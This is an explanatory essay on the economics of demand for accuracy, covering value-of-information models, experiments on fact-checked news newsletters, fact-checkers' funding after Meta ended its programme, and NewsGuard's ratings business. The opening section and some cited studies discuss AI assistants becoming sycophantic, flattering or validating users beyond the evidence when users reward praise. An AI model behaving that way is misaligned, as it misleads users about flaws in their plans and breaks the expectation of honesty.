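# Do People Pay for Tools That Make Them More Accurate?

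## What it means to pay for accuracy

An accuracy tool is a product or service offered as a way to make its users' beliefs or forecasts more correct. Examples include fact-checking sites, forecasting courses, software against errors of judgement, and prediction markets (exchanges where the price of a contract serves as the probability of an event). AI assistants also count, to the extent that people use them to find out what is true. People have long paid for correct information. They used to spend hundreds of dollars or more on encyclopedias, newspapers and how-to guides, until free websites took over most of that market, according to Economics Online's *The Economics of AI Hallucinations*.

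How much people will pay for accuracy has become a practical question for AI, because companies build what earns money and the accurate answer is sometimes not the welcome one. A user who shows an assistant a flawed business plan, for example, may want to hear about the flaw or may want to hear that the plan is good. Competition should make assistants more accurate if users pay to hear about flaws, and more sycophantic if they pay for praise. A sycophantic assistant tends to agree with, flatter or validate its users more than the evidence supports.

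### What a correct belief is worth

Economists usually begin with the instrumental value of information, which is the expected gain from the better decisions it makes possible. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues trace the standard theory to George Stigler's 1961 work. Under that theory, people want information only to the extent that it improves their decisions, and valid information is never worth less than zero because people can ignore it.

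Take a decision that is worth S dollars to someone who gets it right and nothing to someone who gets it wrong. A person with a chance p of being right can expect pS. If a tool raises that chance to q, the expectation becomes qS, so the tool is worth at most the difference, (q − p)S. (This ignores any dislike of risk.)

Suppose that p is 0.6 and q is 0.7. The tool is worth $2 for a choice with $20 at stake. The same tool is worth $5,000 for a choice between two houses where the right one is better by $50,000. If a person will never act on a belief, S is zero, so the tool is worth nothing, however much it improves the belief. People never act on much of what they believe about politics, history and distant countries.

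Even when a belief guides an action, making the belief more accurate may not change the action. A commuter who is 80% sure that the train is faster than the bus, and learns that 65% would be more accurate, still takes the train, so the journey is no better. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) holds that information which leaves a choice unchanged has no instrumental value, and that the first small amounts of information are therefore almost always worth nothing. A tool that makes its users slightly better informed about everything may never change any of their decisions.

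### Why a buyer may refuse a tool that would help

Real buyers depart from this calculation in at least two ways, and each needs a term. Let d be the share of the gain that the buyer can perceive, and let c be the discomfort of being corrected, in dollars. The most that the buyer will pay is then

d(q − p)S − c.

Someone who uses the tool above for ten $20 decisions a month gains $2 on each, or $20 in all. Suppose they notice only a fifth of the improvement (d = 0.2) and would pay $6 a month to avoid being told they are wrong. The tool then seems to be worth $4 − $6 = −$2, so they refuse it even for free. But they would have been $14 better off with it, because the true gain is $20 and the discomfort offsets only $6 of that. With these numbers, they will accept the tool for free only if d is above 0.3, and will pay $5 for it only if d is above 0.55.

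This is a simplification for organising the cases, and not an estimated model. There is experimental evidence behind both terms, all the same.

The evidence on d comes partly from an experiment with real bids. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, and varied whether it failed at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Mean bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. A bidder who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the demonstrated rate, and who did not mind risk, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids therefore fell by six cents between the most and least accurate tools, when they would have fallen by twenty for such a bidder, and participants undervalued the most accurate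 tool the most. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill at it.

Laboratory work on simpler signals gives similar results. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, found that people respond too little to increases in how informative a signal is, and so undervalue high-quality information. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), participants treated very weak signals as if they were about twice as strong as they were, and when offered signals for sale, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. In the terms used here, d can be above 1 for a poor tool and below 1 for a good one. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) cites a study by Hoffman in which business people bidding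 for information about the value of websites also overvalued it in some cases and undervalued it in others.

Buyers of AI answers have to judge accuracy from the text alone, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) rated genuine answers as clearly more accurate than hallucinated (made-up) ones, so d is not zero. But in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), where people chose between cars and the AI tool ran on an older model, those who got wrong information from the tool rated its results as no less reliable than users of ordinary search rated theirs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests one reason: evaluators catch fewer errors as answers become more fluent.

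The discomfort term, c, is based on cases that the standard theory cannot explain. Golman and colleagues point to patients who decline a medical test they could get by ticking a box, even though the result would help them choose a treatment. Their explanation is that news draws attention to a belief, and people prefer not to think about painful beliefs. For the same reason, an employee may leave a manager's evaluation unread despite knowing that it would help. In experiments by Golman and colleagues, people were more eager to see their score on a test when they expected good news.

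c can therefore also be negative. Someone who enjoys hearing that they were right will pay for that pleasure even if the tool has taught them nothing and q equals p. Economists have studied this wish for confirmation in the market for news. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* reviews research finding that fact-checking lowers demand for outlets that share the reader's ideology. Curiosity can also make c negative, since people pay for answers to riddles even when they will never use them.

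A field experiment shows how large these other motives can be. Fuster, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2018), in *Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, asked a broadly representative sample of US households to forecast national house prices, and offered to sell them relevant information first. Half of the respondents had a one-in-ten chance of winning $100 for an accurate forecast, and the other half had the same chance of winning $10. A perfect forecast was therefore worth an average of only $1 in the $10 group. Yet respondents across the experiment gave up an average of $4.16 for the information, and the larger prize raised that figure by only about 20%. They evidently had reasons besides the prize for wanting to know about house prices, perhaps because they owned a house or hoped to. Fewer than half chose the expert forecast, which had the best record of the items on offer,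 and the people who were already most confident in their knowledge of the market bid the most.

### Goods that buyers cannot check

d is likely to be low when the product is a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. Car repairs and medical advice are the textbook examples. By contrast, a shopper can inspect a shirt before buying it and can judge a restaurant meal by eating it. Accuracy tools tend to be credence goods because a person who could easily check the answer would have had little need of the tool.

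Buyers can't easily tell from their own results whether a tool makes them more accurate. Our buyer, who makes ten decisions a month, expects to get seven right with the tool and six without it. But with so few decisions, the buyer will by chance get six or fewer right in about 35% of months even with the tool. Telling the difference with any confidence would take something like a hundred decisions, and many decisions never turn out to be clearly right or wrong.

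*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats paid language-model services as credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot readily verify, and notes that sellers in such markets, including car makers and tobacco companies, have repeatedly exploited this. Buyers can protect themselves to some extent by relying on reputation, learning from other people and checking predictions in hindsight. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), which models competition between prediction providers, cites these defences to justify its assumption that customers go to whichever provider is accurate for them. The same paper concedes that competition may instead push providers to exploit their users' behavioural weaknesses.

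Another defence is to check the answers oneself, which takes effort rather than money. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. If they do what they say, many users already spend time on accuracy. The true rate of checking is probably lower, however, because these are self-reports of a habit that sounds responsible.

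### Who pays, and who else benefits

In many of these markets the user pays nothing, and a third party such as a platform, foundation, advertiser or employer funds the tool. What gets built then depends on why that third party is paying. An employer who bears the cost of an employee's mistakes has a large S and doesn't feel the sting of correction, so by the formula the employer has more reason to buy the tool than the employee does. An advertiser pays for attention, and gains from accuracy only if it keeps people on the page. Third-party revenue is therefore weak evidence that users want to be right, and a tool that earns nothing from its users may still be valuable.

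Accuracy can also be worth much less to the buyer than to everyone together. Suppose a region of ten million people votes on a policy, and the right choice is worth $1,000 to each resident. If better information for one voter raises the chance of the right result by one in ten million, that improvement is worth $1,000 to the residents together but only a hundredth of a cent to the voter who would have to buy the information. The numbers are invented, but the same kind of gap exists wherever people decide things jointly, as well as in vaccination, rumours of a bank failure and jury service. Economists call a benefit to people who don't pay for it a positive externality, and expect markets to supply too little of whatever produces it. So even buyers who judged every tool perfectly and did not mind being corrected would buy less accuracy than is good for the public.

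### What counts as evidence of demand

Stated preference is what people say they want, and revealed preference is what they choose when the choice has consequences. The two often differ. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of what people will pay for AI-written text, calls surveys notoriously poor predictors of behaviour because answering one has no consequences for the respondent. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) raises the same doubt about users of AI assistants, who may ask for accuracy but prefer agreement when they use the assistant.

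Experimenters try to close the gap by making the answer binding. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which Anthis's team used, a participant names the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The participant buys at that price if their bid is at least as high; otherwise there is no sale. Participants do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Someone who values a subscription at $5 but bids $3 will miss the chance to buy it at $4, and someone who bids $7 may have to pay $6 for it. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar method for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, selling access at the researchers' own cost to anyone whose bid covered it.

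The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What the person gives up | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | Their own money, after a period of use | Habit, a forgotten subscription, other features |
| First purchases | Their own money, on the strength of a promise | Marketing, novelty |
| Incentivised choices | Small sums, often supplied by the experimenter | Low stakes, an artificial task |
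| Repeat use of a free product | Time | Convenience, entertainment |
| Surveys | Nothing | A wish to give the respectable answer |

This ranking is of evidence that people want a product. A modest experiment that varies only accuracy can be better evidence that they want it for its accuracy than a million renewals. The choice of measure may also affect whether people appear to prefer sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), where the researchers carried out some participants' choices, people if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary one.

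A vendor's survey shows how little we can conclude from the kind of evidence in the bottom row. EMARKETER's *Consumers will pay up for more accurate AI responses* reported that 42% of Gen Z and 61% of millennials would pay for AI if it meant better, more accurate answers. The figures come from Pearl, which sells AI answers verified by human experts and so has an obvious interest in the result. Pearl's *Americans Are Ready to Sue AI* (2025) gives 42% as the share of all respondents. The research firm Censuswide surveyed the 2,000 US consumers in the sample in December 2024. Both reports can be right if older people were much less willing to pay.

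The release mentions no price, so it counts a person who would pay a cent the same as one who would pay $100 a month. It also describes the accuracy as guaranteed, which sets d to 1 and removes the difficulty that a real buyer faces. Results also vary with the question asked. EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* describes a YouGov poll in which 71% of US adults said they would not pay extra for AI assistant features. When YouGov had earlier asked about such features on smartphones, 45% said they would not pay extra.

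## Experiments on demand for fact-checked news

News is convenient for testing whether people want accuracy because researchers can make a news product more accurate, change nothing else, and count who still wants it. People tend to read outlets that share their politics. Economists have two main explanations for this, which differ on whether readers want the truth.

### Why readers choose news they agree with

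*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who dislike news that contradicts their beliefs but also dislike heavy slanting. Newspapers can slant a story without printing anything false by choosing which facts to report. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can write about fears of recession and print a photograph of people queuing for benefits, while another can point out how small the rise is and quote an optimistic stock-market strategist.

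Let x be what the facts show, b what readers already believe, and w the weight (between 0 and 1) that readers put on confirmation as against an unslanted report. The most profitable story then gives the impression that the truth is

wb + (1 − w)x.

If w is 0.5 and the data indicate 2% economic growth, readers who expect 4% get a story that suggests 3%.

Competition does not remove this slant. If all readers share the same belief, a second newspaper drives the price down but slants exactly as much as the first. If readers disagree, competition makes the slant worse, because similar papers have to compete on price and so they move apart. In the model, each paper ends up slanting towards a point 1.5 times as far from the centre as its own most extreme reader. Only someone who reads both papers can reconstruct the facts.

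*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) presents a model in which news is slanted even though readers want only the truth. Readers cannot observe an outlet's quality, so they judge it partly by whether its reports sound plausible. For example, someone who reads that scientists have achieved cold fusion will reasonably doubt the newspaper before revising their view of physics.

Suppose a reader is 75% sure that a claim is true. An excellent outlet always gets such claims right, an ordinary one gets them right 80% of the time, and the reader thinks a new outlet is equally likely to be either. If the outlet reports that the claim is true, the reader should raise the probability that it is excellent from 50% to about 54%. If it reports that the claim is false, the reader should lower that probability to about 42%. So even when readers reason correctly and don't prefer news that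 agrees with them, an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy has a motive to tell them what they already think.

The two models imply different remedies for slant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant shrinks when the truth comes out quickly, as with weather forecasts and sports results, and persists in coverage of foreign wars or tax policy. Competition also reduces slant, because a rival can expose a false report. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that television news treated Bush and Gore more evenly before the 2000 election in places where more stations competed. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition lowers the price of news but may increase slant.

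Ordinary data on who reads what can't show whether people choose news because it is accurate or because it agrees with them. A conservative who watches Fox News may enjoy agreeing with it or may consider it the most reliable channel. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that both explanations also fit a well-known laboratory finding that people rate research on the death penalty as better done when it supports their own view.

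An experiment can separate the desire for accurate information from other motives for reading news by offering people a more accurate version of the same product. Readers who want only the truth may be indifferent to the improvement, since they can ignore it, but they should never reject a product because of it. If some readers do, they must be getting something from the news besides information.

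### The same newsletter, with and without checks

In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) ran this experiment in January and February 2021 with Americans who had voted for Joe Biden. Congress was then debating Biden's economic relief plan, which included a $1,400 payment to most people, so news about it had some practical use. Participants could sign up for a free weekly newsletter with the three top stories about the plan from MSNBC, a liberal television channel. Half also read that the researchers would fact-check every story and flag any inaccuracies. The checks did not affect which stories the newsletter included, so they could only add information.

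Of the participants who got the offer without fact-checking, 49.7% signed up. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher among those whose offer included fact-checking, a difference that could be due to chance. With over 4,100 people in this comparison, a true increase of more than about 4.5 points is unlikely.

Doubts about the need for fact-checking or the researchers' ability to do it do not explain such a small effect. Most participants (59%) expected at least one of the three stories to contain a factual error. On average, participants expected errors in about 30% of the stories, whereas the researchers found them in two out of 21. About 95% had at least some trust in the researchers' ability to check the stories. Those offered the newsletter with fact-checking rated it as more accurate but were hardly more likely to want it.

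The average combines opposite effects in two groups. Fact-checking lowered the sign-up rate by 6.2 percentage points, from 59.7%, among participants who called themselves "very liberal" (just under a third of the sample), and raised it by 4.5 points, from 45%, among everyone else. Both groups thought the checks made the newsletter more accurate.

Chopra, Haaland and Roth's earlier working paper, *The Demand for Fact-Checking* (2021), has a simple model of why this might happen. A reader who supports the plan expects a friendly outlet to err mostly by praising it too much. Each time a fact-checker catches such an error, the reader gains α from knowing the truth and loses β because a pleasing story turned out to be wrong. Readers whose α is larger than their β therefore want fact-checking, and the rest would rather go without it. An unfriendly outlet errs in the other direction, so catching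 its mistakes is both useful and enjoyable, and every reader should want the checks.

The researchers tested this by offering some participants stories from Fox News instead. Sign-ups rose by 10 percentage points from 34.3% among participants who had passed an attention check, and by 7.9 points from 44.5% in the working paper's full sample. They rose among both the very liberal and the rest, as predicted, but this part of the study had only 558 attentive participants, and the 6.4-point increase among the very liberal could easily be chance.

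Other explanations for the refusals fit less well. If very liberal readers trusted themselves to spot errors, the checks would be worthless to them but not harmful. Participants who were offered fact-checking expected slightly fewer errors in the underlying stories, so readers do not seem to have taken the offer as a hint that the stories were unreliable.

However, the researchers had not planned the split by ideology when they registered the study. They adopted it later because their model suggested it. Their "moderates" are everyone who did not choose "very liberal", and about nine in ten of them called themselves liberal. Only 56% of the original 8,399 participants passed the attention check, and the main results exclude the rest. The effect is also modest in absolute terms, since more than half of the very liberal participants still wanted the newsletter when it came with fact checks.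 If the split holds up, the experiment shows that some people will turn down a free product because someone has made it more accurate.

### Accuracy against confirmation

That study included only Democrats and was mainly about the effect of fact-checking. For *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) recruited supporters of both parties and changed their beliefs about the slant of the Boston Herald, a newspaper about which most participants had no firm opinion.

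The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of proposed laws for Congress and has a reputation for neutrality, had reported that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. The Herald happened to have run one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the lost jobs, so the researchers could describe either one truthfully. They told each participant about one of the two articles, without using the word "bias". Anyone who heard about the second could infer that the newspaper leaned to the right.

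A parallel experiment used the Herald's coverage of a Republican healthcare plan. One article reported that the plan would both reduce the deficit and leave over 20 million more people uninsured, while another mentioned only the rise in uninsured people, which suggested a left-wing slant. In both experiments, participants then decided whether to receive a free weekly newsletter of Herald articles for a month. The table compares people who heard about a one-sided article with people who heard about the balanced one. Accuracy ratings are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings normally vary from person to person.

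| Voters | Apparent slant | Change in rated accuracy | Sign-ups when coverage was balanced | Change in sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Left | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 points (could be chance) |
| Trump | Left | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |
| Trump | Right | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 points (could be chance) |

People avoided slant against their own side and roughly tolerated slant towards it, as one would expect if they cared about both accuracy and confirmation. They would have avoided slant in their favour too if they had wanted only accuracy, and sought it out if they had wanted only confirmation.

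The Biden voters provide the better evidence that readers want confirmation. They thought left-wing slant damaged the newsletter's accuracy about four-fifths as much as right-wing slant did, but their demand fell by less than a third as much. So they knowingly put up with inaccuracy when it favoured their side. The Trump voters' tolerance of right-wing slant is harder to interpret, because they hardly thought it made the newsletter less accurate. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which readers judge congenial reporting to be more reliable. Both explanations of partisan reading therefore seem partly right.

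Chopra and colleagues used these differences to estimate how much each motive counts. They put the weight on accuracy at 41% and on confirmation at 59%, with enough uncertainty that the true split could be even. The estimated weight on accuracy was 35% for Biden voters and 58% for Trump voters, but the Trump estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with almost any value, so this gap does not show that the right cares more about accuracy than the left. An unplanned breakdown suggested that voters without a college degree put less weight on accuracy than graduates did.

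One-sided news can still leave readers better informed. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) distinguishes distortion, which never informs a reader, from selection, which can. An outlet has to leave out most facts, and a reader with a particular decision to make may want one that picks out the facts relevant to it. Few people seem to have seen the Herald's omissions this way. When Chopra and colleagues asked a separate group why the newspaper had reported as it did, 54% of those who heard about one-sided coverage attributed it to political bias, and only 2% to what its readers needed.

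People rarely admit to wanting confirmation. About 17% of those who subscribed after hearing about balanced coverage gave lack of bias as a reason, compared with about 6% of those who subscribed after hearing about one-sided coverage. The latter group more often gave generic reasons instead. Asking customers why they chose a news product is therefore likely to miss a desire for confirmation.

### What people will pay for a check

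None of these newsletters cost anything. Three other studies come closer to asking what a check is worth.

Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024), in *Fake News*, asked 2,413 Americans to divide an imaginary $1,000 between ordinary purchases, health insurance and "misinformation insurance", which they described as protection, such as a fact-checking service, against harm from inaccurate news. Participants then judged whether 20 headlines were true. They got 62% right on average, and about a quarter got fewer than half right, but 83% had rated their ability to spot false news as good or very good.

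Half of the participants learned their score after the first ten headlines. Those who had done worse than they thought lowered their opinion of their own accuracy and then moved more of the imaginary budget to misinformation insurance. This supports the idea that demand for accuracy tools is weak because people think they are already accurate. Someone who is right 62% of the time but believes the figure is 80% would undervalue a service that made them right 90% of the time. By the formula for the value of information, the service is worth $5.60 on a $20 decision, but they would think it was worth $2.

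The dollar figures from such an exercise should not be read as prices people would pay. Participants lost no real money by allocating more to the insurance, and offering three categories may have encouraged them to put something in each. The headline task involved very little real money. Two randomly chosen participants earned $5 for charity for each correct answer, so one more correct answer was worth 0.4 cents on average, too little to justify paying even a dollar for a fact-check. Participants who wanted the insurance must have been thinking of harms outside the experiment, or simply of what a sensible person would say.

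*Willingness to Verify News Headlines*, a laboratory experiment in Mexico, allows a much cleaner comparison between what people would pay for a fact-check and what it is worth. Participants state how much they would pay to learn whether a headline is accurate. The reward for a correct classification, the reliability of the check and the share of false headlines stay the same, while the political content of the headlines and the feedback participants receive vary. The researchers can therefore calculate what someone who cared only about accuracy would pay and compare it with what participants offer.

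Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reward for a correct answer is $10 and the check is right 90% of the time. A participant who is 60% sure of the answer should pay up to $3 for the check, and one who is 80% sure should pay up to $1. These amounts are the same whether the headline is about an election or a football match. If people who are equally sure offer more to check a story about a politician they dislike, they are paying extra for something other than the reward.

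*The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* (Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang, 2025) reports online experiments in which some participants could see fact-checking results before judging the news, and some could earn a bonus for accurate judgements. Checking improved accuracy by over 40%, but the bonus did not make people check more often. They checked less when they had seen the news before or thought it easy to judge. Democrats were more likely to check news that favoured Republicans, which fits the enthusiasm for checks on Fox News.

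Bodishtianu and colleagues conclude that limited attention explains checking better than the value of information does. How strongly their evidence supports this depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose that a check raised someone's chance of being right from 60% to 84%, and that each right answer earned 10 cents. The check would then be worth 2.4 cents, which at a wage of $12 an hour pays for about seven seconds of work. With stakes this small, someone who skipped the check could still be behaving as the standard theory predicts. A bonus of $10 per headline would test that theory much more strictly.

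Even so, the finding agrees with the house-price experiment by Fuster and colleagues, in which a prize ten times larger raised bids for information by only about 20%. In both cases, the size of the prize for a correct answer had little effect on whether people sought help.

### Motivation and ability

Paying people for accuracy does improve it when they only have to think harder. In four experiments with 3,364 US participants, researchers offered some of them up to $1 for correctly judging whether political headlines were true. In the first experiment, those offered the money got an average of 11.0 out of 16 headlines right, compared with 10.4 for the others. Their bias towards news that suited their own party was also about 31% smaller.

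Nearly all of the improvement came from true headlines that were awkward for participants' own side. Participants believed 38% of these without the bonus and 52% with it. The bonus did not make them noticeably better at rejecting false headlines.

Participants couldn't have learned new facts about politics in a few minutes just because they were offered a dollar, so they must already have had some grounds for believing the awkward stories and had not been using them. Alternatively, they may only have been guessing what the researchers would count as true. To test that, the fourth experiment gave one group a short text about how much people value accuracy, and a promise of feedback, instead of money. Belief in awkward true stories still rose in that group, from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for participants who earned money.

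Other rewards can reduce accuracy. In the second experiment, participants who earned money only for accuracy got about 11.0 headlines right. Participants who could earn the same accuracy bonus, but first earned money for predicting which headlines their political allies would like, got about 10.4. People on social media are in a similar position to the second group, since they gain their friends' approval for what they post, though nobody pays them for being right.

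But payment closed only about a tenth of the gap between the unpaid participants' scores and a perfect score. If the bonus rose evenly with the number of correct answers, the improvement earned the typical participant an extra four cents. The rest of the gap could reflect missing knowledge, or a dollar may have been too little to make people try their hardest. Payment raised the number of correct answers by about 6%, whereas the fact-checks in Bodishtianu's experiments raised accuracy by over 40%. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different headlines and participants, but it suggests that lack of ability limits accuracy more than lack of effort does, and that a tool can help much more than extra effort can.

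People who want to be right seem to rely more carefully on their own judgement instead of looking for help. If most of them overrate that judgement, as participants did in the experiment by Assenza and colleagues, then making them care more about accuracy may do little to sell tools that improve it, and showing them their own mistakes could do more.

### From sign-ups to purchases

Chopra and colleagues ran the one direct test of whether newsletter sign-ups are related to spending. They offered 298 people a free newsletter of New York Times stories and also had them bid for a year's subscription to the paper, using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which rewards honest bids. Those who wanted the newsletter bid 26% more for the subscription than those who did not.

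So sign-ups track willingness to pay for an outlet, but not very closely. Suppose everyone who signs up because of fact-checking also becomes willing to pay 26% more for a subscription. The 4.5-point increase in sign-ups among the less partisan Democrats would then raise their average bid by about 1%. Even the 10-point increase for Fox News would add less than 3%, or under $3 on a subscription otherwise valued at $100. This calculation is crude, since nobody has measured how fact-checking itself affects bids, but it shows that a statistically clear effect on free sign-ups can correspond to very little revenue.

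Accepting a newsletter also takes less commitment than buying something. In the fact-checking study, participants who accepted received a link to a website and didn't have to give an email address, so some may have said yes without intending to read anything. These participants would dilute the measured effect if they ignored the product description, and inflate it if they liked the idea of fact-checked news more than the news itself. Subscribers who have to enter a card number have more reason to consider whether they will read what they are buying.

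The imaginary $1,000 budget raises a similar problem. Assenza and colleagues defend it by citing research in which people's answers about how they would spend a tax rebate matched how they actually spent it. But people know from experience how they spend spare cash, and none of them had ever bought misinformation insurance. Assenza and colleagues also acknowledge that experiments tend to find larger effects on whether people intend to vote than on whether they vote.

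Low stakes may bias the results in the other direction. Most people will never make a decision that depends on which newspaper described the minimum wage correctly, so with political news, the wish to have their views confirmed is especially likely to outweigh the wish for accuracy. Chopra and colleagues suggest that news about whether a vaccine works might have produced different results. Someone choosing a medical treatment has much more to lose from believing a welcome but false claim, and party loyalty affects fewer people when the topic is something like knee surgery. These experiments are therefore better evidence about demand for political fact-checking than about demand for accuracy tools in general.

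Even specialists find it hard to predict demand in a setting this simple. Chopra and colleagues showed 65 researchers in media and behavioural economics the full design of the newsletter experiment and the sign-up rates without fact-checking, then asked them to forecast the effect of fact-checking. Their average forecast was close to the truth, but individual forecasts were off by an average of seven points, several times the effect of fact-checking on demand for the MSNBC newsletter.

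## Fact-checking organisations and Ground News

The newsletters in those experiments were free, and so are nearly all real fact-checks. In February 2026 the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets professional standards for the field, surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that only 3.6% of those that answered put any fact-checks behind a paywall. Someone other than the reader usually pays. A few companies sell help with judging the news to businesses or, like the app Ground News, to readers.

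### Who funds the checks

The Network asked each organisation what percentage of its 2025 revenue came from each source, and averaged the answers.

| Source of revenue | Average share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Grants | 46.2% |
| Meta's fact-checking programme | 34.3% |
| Other | 13.6% |
| Training services | 6.4% |
| Advertising | 6.2% |
| TikTok's fact-checking programme | 5.1% |
| Donations or memberships | 4.8% |
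| Media partnerships | 4.6% |
| Other platform programmes | 3.1% |
| Academic partnerships | 2.0% |
| Research or consulting | 2.0% |

The averages add up to about 128%, although each organisation's own answers had to total 100%. This is probably because some organisations left a line blank when it did not apply, and the averages ignore the blanks. If so, the table overstates the shares, especially for sources that few organisations have.

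Donations and memberships are the closest category in the table to payment by readers, and they average less than 5%. Some donors may care more about correcting other people's beliefs than their own.

Free access can't be the whole reason why readers pay so little. The Guardian's website is also free, but *At least 62 English language news publishers now have 100k+ online subs* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the newspaper has more than 1.4 million recurring supporters. Its digital revenue from readers was £107.3 million in the year to March 2025. Some supporters get extras such as full use of the app, but others simply donate. Perhaps readers pay more readily for the daily habit and point of view that a newspaper offers than for corrections.

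Many fact-checkers have financial problems despite growing interest in their work. In the Network's survey, 62% of organisations said their audience grew in 2025 and only 14% said it shrank, yet 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. A fact-checker whose income comes from a foundation may get nothing extra for a larger audience. Much of the growth also seems to come from short videos, which 72% of organisations named among the best ways to reach new people. Watching a free video while scrolling through social media takes a minute at most.

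### What Meta bought

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying outside fact-checkers after the 2016 US election, when critics blamed Facebook for spreading false stories. The fact-checkers investigated and rated suspicious posts but could not delete them. Meta attached warnings to the posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) reports that by early 2025 nearly 160 fact-checking projects were taking part, about a third of all those active in the world.

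Meta paid for independent verdicts, which let it act against false posts without deciding for itself what was true. Its users neither chose the warnings nor paid for them, so the programme's value to Meta depended on how much criticism it deflected, and that changed with the political climate. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end the US programme and rely on notes written by users instead. Francisco (2026) reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* that Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, has described political pressure on American platforms to spend less on fact-checking.

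Meta formally ended the programme only in the United States, but the average share of fact-checkers' revenue that came from Meta fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025. About 45% of organisations lost revenue. The share that added full-time staff fell from 43% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, while the share that cut staff rose from 15% to 38%. The share with budgets between $500,000 and $1 million halved, from 17% to 8.5%, although the share with larger budgets rose.

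Meta was one of several causes. The US government closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, which had funded media organisations in many poorer countries, and the average share of revenue from TikTok fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Many organisations are still vulnerable to Meta's funding decisions. Of the 85 that told the International Fact-Checking Network how much they relied on Meta, 38% got more than half of their revenue from it.

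The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center had relied on Meta for most of its income. Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, responded by seeking work from government bodies and private companies, including a project with the police on scams. Scams are a promising subject for a fact-checker that needs customers, because people lose money when they believe a scam but usually lose nothing by believing a false story about a politician. Baatar also told an online event that "the audience matters most to us now more than it did before".

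Most fact-checkers have survived so far. Duke University's Reporters' Lab counted 437 active projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, the first year in which closures outnumbered launches by three to one. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its main writer took a buyout. But the total has fallen by only about 6% from its peak, even though nearly half of organisations lost revenue in a single year.

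Many of these organisations evidently do the work because they believe in it, and about 60% of those in the Network's survey are nonprofits. But belief doesn't always sustain the work when funding is lost. When Meta withdrew, the conservative site The Dispatch promised to carry on, and its chief executive wrote that it had never expected to make much money from fact-checking. By June 2026 its fact-check section had published only one piece since the previous October, although it had run some checks in other articles and hoped to revive the section.

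### Selling reliability to businesses

NewsGuard shows that a company can make money by rating news sites, at least if it sells to advertisers. The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded it in 2018. Its staff score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false claims, corrects its mistakes and says who owns it. Consumers can subscribe to see the scores beside links in search results and social media feeds, and businesses can license the scores. CNN reviewed the company's accounts and found that it became profitable in 2021 (CNN Business, *A startup that rates the reliability of news sources*).

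Advertisers buy the ratings because they do not know where their advertisements will appear. Software places most online advertising, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). In 2019, the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site controlled by the Russian government. NewsGuard and the measurement firm Comscore estimated in 2021 that advertisers were accidentally spending $2.6 billion a year on untrustworthy sites. These figures come from a company that sells the ratings, but they explain the demand. Advertisers want to avoid embarrassment, so a list of sites to avoid is useful to them even if they never read the news.

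Advertisers also don't feel the discomfort that makes individuals refuse corrections. Nobody at an insurance company minds learning that a site they have never heard of publishes false health advice. In the earlier formula, c is therefore close to zero for an advertiser, and S is the value of its brand's reputation.

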